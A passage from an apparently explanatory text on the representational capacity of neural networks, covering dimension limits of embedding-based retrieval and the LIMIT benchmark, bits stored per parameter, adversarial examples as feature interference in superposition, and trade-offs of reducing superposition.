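### Returning every combination of documents

The limit is clearer in search systems, because researchers know exactly which items the vectors have to represent. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a single vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Here n is the number of dimensions in each vector, M the number of documents and k the number of documents a query should return. A single query can ask for unrelated documents, such as novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand, so a system may need to return many different sets of k documents.

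Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that n limits the number of sets a system can return. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every correct document scores higher than every incorrect one by at least 2γ. The proof works as follows:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ.
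2. Adding these two conditions shows that the difference between the queries has a dot product of at least 4γ with the difference between the documents. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In n dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)ⁿ times the volume of a small one. The number of sets can't exceed this.

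It is the same formula as the earlier limit on the states of neurons with finite precision, for values between −1 and 1 and a resolution of 2γ. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real systems, returning every possible set takes at least the following number of dimensions:

| Documents, M | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
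| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Most web search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. A system with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a collection of ten billion with this margin, although nobody would ever ask for most of those sets.

The result depends on the margin. If a correct document only has to score slightly higher than an incorrect one, with no minimum gap, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or 2k + 1 if all vectors must have length 1. But this construction generally requires unlimited precision, which no computer has.

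Weller and colleagues then looked for the limit in practice. They trained the document and query vectors directly on the test data, without a language model. The test required the system to return every possible pair of documents. They added documents until training no longer reached 100 per cent accuracy.

| Dimensions | Number of documents at which training failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 |
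| 12 | 47 |
| 16 | 79 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

Training failed with far fewer documents than the theorem allows. With four dimensions and γ = 0.1, the theorem allows up to 171 documents, but training failed at 10. With five or more dimensions, a solution without a margin exists for any number of documents, so these failures come from the training method and limited precision as well as from geometry. Weller and colleagues note that other researchers solved the same kind of problem in fewer dimensions with a different loss. Extrapolating their own curve, they predict failure at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but the last prediction is for vectors with about 90 times as many dimensions as any they tested.

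They also built a test set, LIMIT, to see how real embedding models perform. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "who likes apples?" and exactly two correct answers. All the answers come from 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

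| Method | Dimensions | Correct documents in the top 2 of 46 | Correct documents in the top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per document | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | roughly one per word | 97.8% | 93.6% |

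Most of the shortfall in these scores must come from how the embedding models learn to use their dimensions, not from having too few. The models have thousands of dimensions, while vectors trained directly on the 46 documents needed only 12. The number of dimensions does matter, since Promptriever found only 6.1 per cent of the correct documents in the small version when the researchers cut its vectors to 32 dimensions. Training another model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents in its top ten from nearly zero to only 2.8 per cent, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the low scores. The task is easy for a model that can read the documents and queries together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them at once with the 46 documents.

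BM25, an older method that looks for matching words, does well because it is close to a local code. Each word has its own dimension, so "apples" doesn't interfere with "sports cars". But this also makes BM25 vulnerable to changes in wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89 per cent, below the scores of most embedding models. Qwen3 Embed's score fell by 39 per cent. The overlap between related items helps embedding models here, as it did with Hinton's chimpanzees and gorillas.

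### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers also measure capacity as the amount of information a model's parameters store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. A model can't infer random facts, so it has to store them, and the amount of information they contain is easy to calculate. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and specifying all of a person's attributes takes about 47.

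Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, or roughly 23 parameters for each person's attributes. They stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

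In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Specifying a token takes 10 bits if it is equally likely to be any of 1,024. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, an efficient code that uses the model's predictions needs only 2 bits, so the model has memorised the other 8. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

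The exact number depended on the shape and precision of the model. Across 16 small models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9 per cent. On real text, models memorised individual examples until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorised less and learned more general patterns.

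*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Both results measure storage across the weights of the whole model, not how many directions fit in the activation vector of one layer. Adding layers of the same width gives a model more parameters to store facts in without adding dimensions to any layer. New facts don't necessarily need new directions either. If a model already has directions for months and cities, storing another person's birthday takes new connections to those directions.

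Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this distinction. Capacity stayed near 2 bits per parameter across models of different widths and depths, even those without the neuron layers that transformers usually place between attention layers. The result is more relevant to how much a network can compute. Under Adler and Shavit's parameter-counting limit, a network with two usable bits per weight instead of eight would need at least 2,150 neurons, rather than 1,075, to compute a million chosen ANDs.

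### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Someone who knows a network's directions can choose a small change to the input so that all the interference adds up instead of partly cancelling. Researchers call such a change adversarial.

If 10,000 features have random directions on 1,000 neurons, an attacker who can slightly raise or lower each feature's strength can cause a false reading for "is in French". A typical feature's overlap with French is about 0.025, either positive or negative. The attacker raises every feature with a positive overlap by 0.002 and lowers every feature with a negative one by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.00005 to the reading for French, but 10,000 of them add about 0.5, enough to reach the threshold used earlier. Sparse optimisation may not prevent this, because its guarantee covers only inputs with few active features, and this attack changes every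 feature.

If the features didn't share neurons, the attacker's best option would be to put the whole change into the French feature. For a change of the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared components), sharing lets the attacker move the reading √(1 + M/n) times as far, or 3.3 times in this example. Elhage and colleagues measured an effect of similar size in their 2022 toy models, where vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition appeared. They varied superposition by making the features sparser, which also changes the task, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

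*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the argument to deep networks. Negative biases suppress small false readings only while total interference stays below a threshold. An attack can push interference above that threshold in one layer, and the resulting false features then cause further interference in the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes vulnerability to interference, based on experiments with toy models and public datasets. Its attacks use the network's gradients to find the most harmful change.

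Bereska and colleagues trained several types of image classifier on attacked images and found that learning to resist attacks did not always reduce neuron sharing, which they measured with their effective number of features, F. On simple tasks, networks with plenty of room became more robust while F increased. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, F decreased. If sharing were the main cause of vulnerability, this training should reduce it. The researchers conclude that their results contradict the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability.

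The results rule out a fixed relation between robustness and F, but interference could still make attacks possible. F counts the features a network uses, while an attack's success depends on how much those features overlap and how strongly the output depends on them. When F is below n, a network can add features without overlap. Even when F exceeds n, training could rearrange the feature directions so that the most harmful combinations do less damage. A better test would change the overlaps directly while keeping the task and features the same.

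### What it costs to share less

Liu and colleagues also found that toy models with more superposition had a lower loss than models of the same width with less. They therefore suggest encouraging superposition in language models, so that smaller models could match larger ones. This would conflict with the aim of making networks easier to interpret. For that aim, Barez and colleagues list training methods that limit the number of active features or non-zero weights.

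Limiting the number of non-zero weights gives each neuron fewer inputs, so it has fewer ways to mix unrelated features, but the layer will probably need more neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights. If each neuron may keep only ten, the layer needs 100,000 neurons to have as many weights. Fewer neurons might be enough, because the choice of connections also carries information. Choosing 10 of 1,000 inputs can convey up to 78 bits per neuron, compared with 20 bits for the ten weights at 2 bits each, though training may not come close to that limit.

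Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, can also reduce sharing. Bereska and colleagues found that it lowered the effective number of features, and suggest that its effect is like that of shrinking the layer. A network can protect a feature against dropout by spreading it over several neurons. Although this makes individual neurons more polysemantic, the redundant copies take up room that other features could have used.

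Another approach is to add neurons without using all of them on every input. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than ordinary models, although they used just 8.8 per cent of their parameters on any one token. Dividing a model into experts therefore reduces its storage capacity only slightly. This result doesn't show that the models have less superposition, because a model can store the same number of bits with or without overlapping directions. Testing the prediction would require comparing the features and their overlaps in the two kinds of model.
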